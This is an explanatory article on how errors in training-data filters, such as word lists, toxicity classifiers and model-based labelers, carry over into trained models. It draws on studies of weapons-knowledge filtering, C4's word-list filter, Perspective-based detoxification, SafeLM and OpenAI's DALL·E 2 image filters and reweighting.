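# When one model decides what another must not learn: how labeling errors reach the trained model

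## How a labeler's mistakes become a trained model's mistakes

A labeler is anything that sorts items into categories for training an AI model. It can be a list of forbidden words, a small classifier, or a large language model with written instructions. Developers use labelers to decide what a new model must not learn. For example, a labeler may mark a document as weapons-related, and the document is then left out of training, or it may mark an answer as abusive, and training then penalizes that answer. The target is the content, knowledge or behavior that developers want to keep out of the model.

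Filtering training data is now common practice. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists it among five kinds of safeguard in current use. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions filtering for "quality and safety", and lists keyword rules and model-based classifiers among the tools that may screen out illegal material. Developers can also use one labeler for several models. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content when it trained gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. The filters presumably missed the same kinds of content both times.

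A labeler's mistakes carry over to the trained model because the model trains only on text that the filter let through and cannot correct for a wrong label.

### From a definition to a trained model

The process begins with a written definition of what the model should not learn. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted models that know biology but not medicine, as a harmless test case for removing dangerous knowledge, so they had to decide where medicine ends. Their tests count anatomy and virology as medicine. Someone else could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere, and no later step would correct a mistake in the definition.

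Reference labels come next. These are examples that somebody has already sorted, and every later step treats them as true. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models from scratch without knowledge related to biological weapons, took most of its reference labels from the makers of a benchmark called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge close to weapons work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built it, in *The WMDP Benchmark*, as a stand-in that could be published in place of the dangerous knowledge itself. The final version has 3,668 questions with four choices each, so a model that scores near 25% is guessing and probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too, but a high score does not prove that a model could help anyone build a weapon.

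The benchmark comes with two collections of text. The forget set is the data whose influence developers want to remove. For WMDP's biology questions, it consists of 24,453 scientific papers, including those the question writers used. The retain set is the data whose influence developers want to keep. Here it consists of 66,360 papers on general biology, excluding any that were in the forget set or matched keywords for the dangerous topics.

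Scientific papers look little like the rest of the web, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that a labeler trained only on papers would fail on other kinds of text. So they used one language model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another to label about 75,000 web documents. Of the 67,517 target examples in the labeler's training data, only 15,231 are original papers. Language models wrote or labeled the other 77%. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had no labeled documents for testing their weapons-content labelers, so they prompted a language model to write both the harmful and the harmless ones.

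Developers then train a labeler on such examples or prompt one with the definition. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard for the second approach. The user supplies a written policy, and the model classifies content against it. O'Brien and colleagues took the first approach, in two stages. A language model picked 6,178 technical terms out of the target papers, and any document with two or more of those terms went on to a small classifier. The classifier split long documents into chunks and scored each one. If any chunk scored above the threshold for flagging, the whole document was flagged.

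The training intervention determines what happens to a flagged item. The simplest intervention is to drop it. Rathi and Radford drop single tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep the rest of the document. Unlearning happens after a model has learned the material. Developers train the model further to disrupt its processing of the forget set while trying to keep its behavior steady on the retain set. They can also penalize a finished model's outputs. Newer methods still depend on labels. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a network with removable compartments, where virology text may update only the virology compartment, which developers can later delete. If virology text is mislabeled "general", its content goes into the part of the network that developers keep.

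In the last step, evaluation, developers test the trained model on the knowledge it should lack, often with WMDP, and on the knowledge it should still have. Rathi and Radford also used a model at this step, Claude Sonnet 4, to remove stray documents from their test texts and to grade the trained models' free-form answers. If the original definition leaves something out, the reference labels may leave it out too, so the labeler never learns to flag it, and the test may include no question about it.

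People cannot do the middle steps themselves because there is too much to read. O'Brien and colleagues filtered 409,935,485 documents for the main phase of training alone. One person reading a document a minute would need more than 3,000 years of full-time work to read them all, and this was a small research corpus of roughly 500 billion tokens. OpenAI says the text used to train GPT-6 Astra exceeds 10 trillion tokens, which would be over eight billion documents of the same average length.

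The better language models cost too much to run over a whole corpus. Chen and colleagues ruled out Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that reason and used a much smaller model. In the two-stage pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues, the large model helped to write the word list and some of the labels, while word lookups and the small classifier did the scanning. All the model work behind the filter, including its preparation, took 0.83% as much computing as training did. The large model's judgments therefore reach the corpus only indirectly, and the small model adds its own errors to the large model's.

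### Counting the mistakes

A labeler can go wrong in two ways. A miss (a false negative) is a target item that it fails to flag. A false alarm (a false positive) is a harmless item that it flags. Take a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 5,000 of them target, and a labeler that flags 98% of the target documents and 8% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged and dropped | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4,900 | 100 (misses) | 5,000 |
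| Harmless | 79,600 (false alarms) | 915,400 | 995,000 |
| Total | 84,500 | 915,500 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, the share of all target items that the labeler flags, is 4,900 out of 5,000, or 98%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are target, is 4,900 out of 84,500, or just under 6%, so the filter removes about sixteen harmless documents for every target document it removes.

The labeler is right about 98% of target documents and 92% of harmless ones, but harmless documents outnumber target documents by 199 to 1, so most of the documents it flags are harmless. On a test set of 5,000 target and 5,000 harmless documents, the same labeler flags only 400 harmless documents, and its precision is 92%. A precision figure is therefore of little use unless it was measured on a mix of documents similar to the real corpus.

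O'Brien and colleagues' figures for their word list show the effect. On a test mix drawn from the WMDP collections, recall was 98.02% and precision 58%. When they added web documents to the mix, recall hardly moved (98.21%) but precision fell to 44%. The 44% is almost certainly not the precision on the training data, though a reader of *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) could easily take it for that, because the paper cites it beside the fact that the filter removed over 8% of that data. The word list alone dropped 8.42% of documents in the main phase. If 44% of those had been true targets, close to 4% of an ordinary English web corpus would concern knowledge related to biological weapons. Yet when the small classifier reviewed the same flagged documents at a threshold of 0.5, it confirmed only 0.94% of the corpus as targets. The classifier also misses some targets,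 but the word list's precision on real web text was probably far below 44%.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. A lower threshold flags more documents, so recall rises or stays the same while false alarms increase. In the late phase of training, which used a richer selection of scientific text, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of documents and a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96%. That phase had about 89 million documents, so the difference was about 2.6 million documents. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much. Threshold values can't be compared directly between labelers, so the 0.939 that Chen and colleagues chose for theirs isn't necessarily stricter or more lenient.

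Whether it is better to remove too much or too little depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which error rates don't measure. A developer worried about pathogens may be willing to lose sixteen harmless documents for each dangerous one removed, but a developer filtering out rude language has less reason to accept that loss.

### Random and systematic error

Recall is an average, so it doesn't show where the misses are. If the labeler missed the 100 documents at random, each target document had a 2% chance of being missed, whatever it was about. About 2% of the target text in every topic and language would then remain.

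Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 target documents are in Portuguese, and that the labeler misses all of them but catches all the others. Overall recall is still 98%, but recall in Portuguese is zero, and the model trains on all 100 Portuguese documents. If the people who tested the labeler had only English examples, they would have measured a recall of 100%. A blind spot is a recognizable kind of target item that a labeler systematically misses. Language is an obvious candidate. O'Brien and colleagues filtered an English corpus, whereas OpenAI describes the data for GPT-6 Astra as multilingual.

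The two kinds of error also respond differently to extra effort. Suppose a second labeler also has 98% recall, and any document that either labeler flags is dropped. If their misses are random and independent, both will miss only 2% of 2% of the 5,000 documents, or two documents. But if both learned from the same English reference labels, all 100 Portuguese documents will remain in the training data. Unless the checkers know where to look, spot checks don't help much either, because only one in every 9,155 kept documents is a miss.

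Random misses can still do harm. A fact that appears in only one target document has a 2% chance of getting past the filter, but if it appears in fifty, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 64%. Random error therefore tends to let through widely repeated facts, while a blind spot can let through rare information in full. For dangerous knowledge, blind spots are usually the greater worry, because an attacker could look up widely repeated facts anyway.

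False alarms can cluster in the same way, because word lists don't spread their errors evenly across subjects. If they did, the 79,600 wrongly dropped documents would make up 8% of the text on each harmless subject, and training on 92 articles about gardening instead of 100 would hardly change the model. But the sample of listed terms that O'Brien and colleagues publish includes "memory b cells", "immunosuppressive therapies", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". Under the stricter version of their filter, any two listed terms were enough to remove a document, so it would keep an article on gardening but might well remove one written for transplant patients.

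### Three routes into the trained model

Labeling errors reach the trained model by three routes, and which ones are open depends on the intervention.

When a labeler misses text that should have been filtered out, the model learns from it. How much a few misses matter is unsettled. Shilov and colleagues are pessimistic because larger models need fewer examples to learn something. In their small-scale experiments, filtering lost much of its effect once even a modest share of the target text went unlabeled. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents. Some of these quoted a little French, which was enough for researchers to get basic French out of the model. But imperfect filters clearly have some effect. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter lowered accuracy on a fill-in version of the WMDP biology questions from 36% to 24%, the level of guessing, so whatever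 its word list missed did not give the model knowledge that this test could detect.

The model does not learn content that the filter wrongly flags. With the same strict filter, the average over four general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 56.05% to 55.53%, but the drop was uneven. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by 1.7 points, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, did not change. Differences of this size between single training runs could be noise, but the pattern is consistent with a filter whose false alarms are concentrated in scientific writing. A similar error can occur in unlearning, where a harmless text in the forget set teaches the model to get worse at something harmless.

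When the labeler is a judge, it scores the model's own outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. A harmful answer that the judge fails to flag earns the same reward as a good one, or a higher reward if the harm made the answer more appealing. A filter screens a fixed corpus, so 100 missed documents remain 100. But a model in training shifts toward outputs that score highly, including harmful ones the judge misses, so the number of misses can grow.

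## Toxicity filters for text: whose writing is removed

Developers filtered web text for offensive language years before they filtered it for weapons knowledge, so toxicity filters have the longest record of false alarms. Much of that record concerns C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built to train a language model called T5. They started with the April 2019 snapshot of the web from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, and cleaned it in several steps. One step removed every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

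Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word-list filter. The filter had removed 30 million of 395 million pages (7.6%), but those pages held 21% of the text. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its topic.

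The auditors sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. The other 69% weren't all false alarms, since some clusters were hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

To see whose English the list removed, Dodge and colleagues used a model that estimates a text's dialect from its words, trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to US census data on race and ethnicity. The list removed 42% of the pages that the model classed as African American English, 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. These rates are rough because the list includes a reclaimed slur that some Black speakers use among themselves, so that single word could both put a page in the African American category and trigger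 its removal. African American English is scarce in C4 mainly for reasons other than the list. It makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus and would have made up roughly 0.11% without the list.

The audit also covered 22 groups of identity terms and found that the filter was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a hand-read sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was arguably fair to remove, but several pages dealt with same-sex marriage or dating.

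The list also affected T5's vocabulary. Its developers derived the model's word pieces from the cleaned corpus, where "sex" never occurs, so the model receives the word as "s" followed by "ex".

Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to filter web data. Not all developers followed this advice, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still calls toxic keyword dictionaries a popular filtering mechanism.

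### Models trained on what a classifier keeps

A classifier can in principle tell an insult from a harmless use of the same word, such as in a wedding announcement. Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on online comments that people had rated. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

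In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and on three versions of it filtered with Perspective. The strictest filter dropped every document scoring above 0.05 and left 22% of the corpus, although only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more. It did reduce toxicity, as measured by Perspective itself. Given a harmless prompt and 25 tries, the unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation 44% of the time, and the strictly filtered model 17%.

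Filtering raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well. With filtering, loss rose for both, but more for actresses. Text about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than text about European Americans but had the largest increase of any ethnic group tested. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, which the model already predicted better.

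Loss can understate this sort of damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that when a filter screens a finished model's outputs and every text has at least a probability *ε* of getting through, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most −ln(*ε*)/*n*. A filter that blocked 99% of all texts about women would keep users from seeing almost anything the model wrote about them, but would raise the loss on a text of 100 tokens by at most 0.046 per token.

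Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 after its original training. One method uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text. This method raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The dialect comparison was well controlled because each White-aligned tweet had an equivalent in African American English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. Strengthening another of the methods raised this ratio to almost 400.

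Human raters who compared continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect also found that the detoxified models did worse on the African American English prompts, especially at staying on topic. Only one of the four methods retrains the model on filtered text, but all four rely on the same labeled comments, which suggests that the labels are the source of the problem.

### How an identity word becomes a warning sign

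Xu and colleagues describe two sources of the bias in those comments. People aim many insults at minorities, so the names of minority groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. Raters who don't know African American English also often mistake harmless comments in it for toxic ones.

Suppose 5% of all comments used to train a classifier are toxic, but 40% of those containing "gay" are. The classifier learns to raise the toxicity score whenever the word appears, because this reduces its errors on those comments. Developers then run it on web pages, where, say, 5% of pages with the word are toxic. The classifier still raises the score by as much as before, so a wedding notice or a clinic's website scores higher than the same page would without the word. If the threshold for removal is low, this increase is enough to remove the page. Turns of phrase from a dialect can raise the score in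 the same way.

The language model trains on the remaining text, which contains fewer uses of the word, especially ordinary ones. As a result, the model gets worse at reading and writing about the people the word refers to. A developer who tests the model with the same classifier won't see a problem, because a model that avoids the subject scores better.

Welbl and colleagues found this by asking people to rate the outputs. Among outputs produced after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of those that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be false alarms. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Perspective flagged continuations of prompts in African American English as toxic more often than continuations of White-aligned prompts (22% against 14%), while human raters found little toxicity in either. A year earlier, in *RealToxicityPrompts*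 (2020), the benchmark used in these tests, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues had asked whether biases in the models that select training data might have side effects on the trained model.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compares seven filters on the same text. Two are word lists, the one from C4 and a list of hate terms from the HateBase database. Three are toxicity classifiers: Perspective, profanity-check (which the makers of the Pile corpus used) and a FastText classifier used for the Dolma corpus. The last two are quality filters, which keep documents that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

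The study used five samples from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, each with about 103,000 English documents. Software found people's names, matched them to Wikipedia titles, and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, derived mainly from Wikidata. This produced about 128,000 mentions per sample. "Post-colonial" means, roughly, people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans. The method counts only people with an entry in Wikidata, so it measures who is written about, unlike the dialect figures, which measure who is writing.

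| Share of mentions removed | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
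| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed women at higher rates than men of the same origin, except that Perspective removed women and men in the post-colonial group at the same rate. Among Westerners, Perspective's gap was two hundredths of a percentage point. Stranisci and Hardmeier's claim that women are "always" the most affected is therefore a bit strong. The quality filters removed men at higher rates.

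The gaps in removal rates also barely change the overall balance. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list, the harshest of the five toxicity filters, is applied. The original C4 filter probably had a larger effect, since it dropped whole pages and this experiment dropped only sentences. OpenAI found that filtering images for DALL·E 2 similarly reduced the share showing women, and corrected for it.

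Some of these removals were correct. The most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor, and the C4 list exists partly to remove pornography. The comparison had no human labels for the sentences, so it can't separate correct removals from false alarms. A few matches do look like errors. One of the five most frequent hits on the C4 list was "dick", which in sentences about named people probably includes many men named Dick. One of the five most frequent hits on the HateBase list was "married to".

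Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how much harmful text was left behind only for the two quality filters. They counted a sentence as harmful if the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged it. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of all sentences but left 90.5% of the harmful ones (elsewhere they report 93.5%). The OpenWebText filter removed 45% of all sentences and left 69.3% of the harmful ones. With both filters, harmful sentences were more likely to remain than the average sentence, so a quality filter is a poor substitute for a safety filter.

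The same test can't evaluate the five toxicity filters because its definition of harm comes from them. The filters also disagree with one another, so a developer who chooses one is also choosing what counts as toxic. For example, profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

### SafeLM: 10,000 labels for 600 billion tokens

Some newer filters get their labels from large language models. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score 10,000 texts for safety, from 0 (safe) to 5, though their methods section names a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. They trained a small classifier on such labels and used it to filter 600 billion tokens (60 million per label) for SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

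When a classifier learns from thousands of labels, random errors partly cancel out, but consistent errors don't. If the labeling model scored texts in African American English one point too high, the classifier would learn to treat the dialect as a sign of danger, and would do so on every page in the corpus written in it. Testing wouldn't reveal this bias, because the test labels also came from GPT-4o-mini. A classifier that copied the bias would do better on the test than one that didn't.

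GPT-4o-mini may or may not have that particular bias, but several choices made over-flagging likely. The scoring instructions give two points for brief mentions of political or religious beliefs. A second model, Qwen 2.5-7B, also scored the texts, and the higher of the two scores was used. To give the classifier more toxic examples, Maini and colleagues added 3,000 toxic statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups, apparently without its harmless statements about the same groups. Identity words may therefore again have been associated with harm in the training data. Maini and colleagues did check for over-flagging when they chose the second model, and found that one candidate had given a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a score of 3 for "illegal activity".

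SafeLM's developers rewrote flagged text instead of only dropping it, so false alarms have unusual consequences. A language model turned pages with scores of 1 to 3 into podcasts, lessons and parent-child conversations for middle-school students. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A page in African American English that scored too high might therefore keep its facts but lose its dialect. A harmless page with a score of 4 would teach the trained model to refuse something harmless.

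### Does a model need some toxic text?

Maini and colleagues rewrote pages because removing them seemed to make the model easier to attack. When they trained a model only on text with a score of 0, attacks meant to draw out harmful answers succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on the raw data. Both models had gone through safety training and then fine-tuning on math problems. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Their explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A five-point difference between two models is weak evidence for that, but two other groups found related effects.

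Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, some of them on data filtered with Perspective at five thresholds. Models trained on more heavily filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognizing toxicity, even after fine-tuning on that task. Models recognized toxicity best when an inverse filter had removed the *least* toxic documents from their training data.

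The strictest filter, which removed 39% of C4, also lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues say the loss of data may be partly to blame, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed 54% raised the same average by 0.7%. They also note that "toxic" in their experiments only means that the text triggered the classifier. Some of the damage may therefore come from removing text wrongly flagged as toxic, and a more accurate filter might do less damage.

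In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately mixed posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, into a fixed amount of C4, in shares from 0% to 25%, and trained one-billion-parameter models on each mixture. Without further intervention, the models trained with 4chan posts were more toxic. On ToxiGen prompts, outputs scored 41 out of 100 for toxicity on Perspective without 4chan and 50 with 10% of it.

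Steering the models reversed the order. Steering means finding the direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the other way while the model writes. Under weak steering, the clean model scored 36 and the 10% model scored 16, with almost the same loss on ordinary text. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on few examples of a concept represents it in a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so pushing against it also disturbs them. With more examples, the concept gets a more distinct direction. In this experiment, the benefit peaked at around 10%.

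The effect also depended on the method. With preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, 10% toxic data lowered the toxicity score from 39 to 27. With ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the score fell only from 39 to 38. Because the scores came from Perspective, a steered model would also have scored better if it had simply stopped mentioning gay people.

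These experiments provide fair support for leaving some toxic text in the training data of a model that will get further training or steering, at least if the model is small. They are weaker evidence about filters for dangerous knowledge. Toxicity is mostly a matter of behavior. A model can insult people using words it needs anyway, so developers want it to recognize insults and not produce them. By contrast, developers would like a model never to learn instructions for growing a pathogen, since it can't reveal what it hasn't learned. The strict filter of O'Brien and colleagues lowered a model's score on weapons-related biology to the level of guessing, whereas even the cleanest model of Li and colleagues still wrote plenty of toxic text.

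The distinction isn't completely clear, because a model without knowledge of pathogens might also fail to detect a dangerous question about them. Rathi and Radford tested this possibility by giving models refusal training after token filtering.

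## OpenAI's image filter for DALL·E 2: measuring and repairing over-removal

Image filters can remove some groups of people more than others, just as toxicity filters for text do. The best-documented case is DALL·E 2, a 2022 model that generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after removing those its classifiers flagged as graphic violence or sexual content. In a post that year, OpenAI explained how it built the classifiers, how they skewed a trained model and how it corrected part of the skew. Its recent documents are much less detailed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, mentions "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers, but doesn't report how much data was removed or how that affected who appears in the rest.

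### Building the classifiers

OpenAI began with a written specification of each category and a few hundred positive and negative examples. The approach came from an earlier image generator, and *GLIDE* (2021) describes that version in more detail. To find violent images, GLIDE's developers searched their data for words such as "weapon" using CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features, the numbers it produces to describe each image. Then they labeled more images that the classifier scored as borderline, retrained it, and repeated the process several times.

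For DALL·E 2, OpenAI also used active learning, in which the current classifier's output helps determine which images people label next. The company used one method to reduce false alarms and another to reduce misses.

To reduce false alarms, people labeled images that the classifier had flagged. OpenAI set the threshold for nearly 100% recall at this stage, so most of the flagged images were harmless, and the harmless ones became training examples of what not to flag. The labelers also saw fewer violent and sexual images as a result.

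Checking flagged images can't reveal how many violent images a classifier failed to flag. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 images and people find that 300 of them are violent, so precision is 30%. Recall is 100% if the dataset has 300 violent images in total but only 10% if it has 3,000, and the flagged images could be the same in both cases.

Random spot checks of unflagged images would rarely turn up a miss, so OpenAI searched around known errors instead:

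1. It split the labeled images into two parts, trained a classifier on one part and tested it on the other. It did this hundreds of times with different splits, to find violent or sexual images that classifiers tended to miss when they hadn't trained on them.
2. It searched the unlabeled images for the nearest neighbors of these missed images, meaning those with the most similar features.
3. People labeled the neighbors, which gave the classifier new examples of the kinds of image it had been missing.

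The repeated splitting matters because a classifier usually classifies its own training examples correctly, even when it would miss similar images it wasn't trained on. With enough computing power, a round of training and searching took minutes.

Nearest-neighbor search needs at least one known example to start from, so it can't find a blind spot that nobody has an example of. For example, GLIDE's developers trained its hate-symbol filter on pictures of two symbols common in America, the swastika and the Confederate flag, and thought other hateful symbols had probably stayed in the data. Searching for images similar to a swastika is unlikely to turn up a symbol from another country that looks nothing like it.

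The features can also miss relevant details. GLIDE's developers also wanted to remove all images of people, and an early version of that filter missed some people who were in poor light or partly hidden. Switching to a version of CLIP that processes images in finer detail fixed all the failures they knew of. If the features contain little information about a person in the dark, extra labels may not help much.

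Testing for misses was also limited. GLIDE's developers tried their violence filter on a separate batch of 1,024 images and found no misses. But if 1% of those images were violent, the batch had only about ten of them, and a filter that misses a quarter of violent images would still have a 6% chance of catching all ten.

### Why OpenAI chose to remove too much

When OpenAI ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset, it set the thresholds to favor recall over precision. It reasoned that developers can always train a model on more data later, but that making a model forget something is much harder.

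The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI says most of the removed images didn't violate its content policy, which puts the filters' precision below 50%. At that rate, filtering 100 million images would remove at least two and a half million that complied with the policy.

OpenAI's reasoning is sound but limited, because developers can only add back what they know is missing. Losing 5% of the data would have mattered less if the loss had been spread evenly.

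### Fewer women in the data and in the outputs

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. It didn't run this comparison on DALL·E 2 itself. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent content, as intended. But it also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered model drew more men than women.

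A few prompts are weak evidence, so OpenAI also counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The classifiers used only the images, so the captions provided a separate check on the filtering.

Counting keywords across hundreds of millions of captions took only a few minutes. Even so, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of another image dataset, reported that nobody had yet measured how a widely used filter based on CLIP changed the demographic makeup of training data. Keyword counting is limited because OpenAI chose the keywords by hand, so it could find only the imbalances it thought to look for, and because many captions don't mention the gender of the person in the picture.

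The captions also changed surprisingly little compared with the outputs. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have made up 47.8% of the two afterwards. That alone hardly explains why female CEOs almost disappeared. The filters may have removed a larger share of the pictures of women in business settings, which a count of single words wouldn't show. The model may also have exaggerated the imbalance. GLIDE's developers found that guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely, amplified the model's biases. For example, it made the model even more likely to draw a church when asked for "a religious place". The result may also be partly due to chance, since OpenAI doesn't say how many images of CEOs it generated.

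### Skewed data or a biased classifier

OpenAI suggested two reasons why the filter removed more pictures of women than of men. The source data may show women in sexualized contexts more often, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women. Or the classifier may be biased because of how OpenAI built it or defined the category. If the definition counted bikinis as sexual but not swimming trunks, a classifier that applied it correctly would still remove more pictures of women.

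Caption counts can't distinguish between these causes. Take 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and suppose the filter removes 140 and 60 of them, including every target image. The table shows two ways this could happen:

| | Target images removed | Harmless images removed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skewed data:** women | 90 | 50 of 910 | 5.5% |
| **Skewed data:** men | 5 | 55 of 995 | 5.5% |
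| **Biased classifier:** women | 5 | 135 of 995 | 13.6% |
| **Biased classifier:** men | 5 | 55 of 995 | 5.5% |

To tell the two causes apart, people would have to label a sample of the images and compare the false-alarm rates for women and men. OpenAI's post includes no such comparison, and both causes may have contributed. The answer matters for improving the filter because a more accurate classifier would close the gap if the classifier is biased, but would widen it in relative terms if the data is skewed, since a perfect filter would remove 90 images of women and 5 of men.

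### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI's repair works whichever the cause, because it gives more weight to the kinds of image that the filter removed most. OpenAI aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so two thirds of the remaining images are cats. Developers can restore the balance by counting the training loss on each remaining dog image twice, which has the same effect as showing the model each one twice.

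A real dataset has too many kinds of image to do this by hand. OpenAI therefore trained a second classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to estimate which dataset each image came from. The method is similar to the one in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019).

Let *u* be the share of the unfiltered dataset that consists of a certain kind of image, and *f* that kind's share of the filtered dataset. Because the classifier sees equal numbers from both, an image of this kind comes from the unfiltered dataset with probability *u*/(*u* + *f*) and from the filtered one with probability *f*/(*u* + *f*). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the weight:

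P(unfiltered|image) / P(filtered|image) = *u*/*f*

With this weight, images of this kind contribute *f* × *u*/*f* = *u* to training, the same share as before filtering. If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

For 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, the calculation looks like this:

| | Kept | *u* | *f* | P(unfiltered) | Weight | Kept × weight |
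|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 500 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 375 |
| Dogs | 250 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 375 |

Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, as in the simple version.

The second classifier must not learn too precisely which images the filter removes. Every image the filter kept is in both datasets. Each dog image it kept is one of 2,000 unfiltered images and one of 750 filtered images, so its *u*/*f* is (1/2,000)/(1/750) = 0.375, and the same is true of each cat image it kept. A classifier that had learned exactly which images the filter removes would therefore give all the remaining images the same weight, and dogs would still make up only a third of the training data. A weaker classifier that recognizes dogs, but can't distinguish the ones the filter would remove, gives the remaining dog images extra weight to make up for the missing ones.

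OpenAI's classifier was a linear probe on a small CLIP model, meaning it computed a weighted sum of the model's features. A classifier can also be too weak. One that couldn't tell cats from dogs, for example, would give every image a weight of 1.

The classifier's probabilities also have to be accurate. If the true probability for a kind of image is 0.7, the correct weight is 2.3, but a classifier that estimates 0.8 gives a weight of 4. Choi and colleagues recommend checking the classifier's probabilities on images it hasn't trained on, though they warn that passing this check doesn't guarantee good weights.

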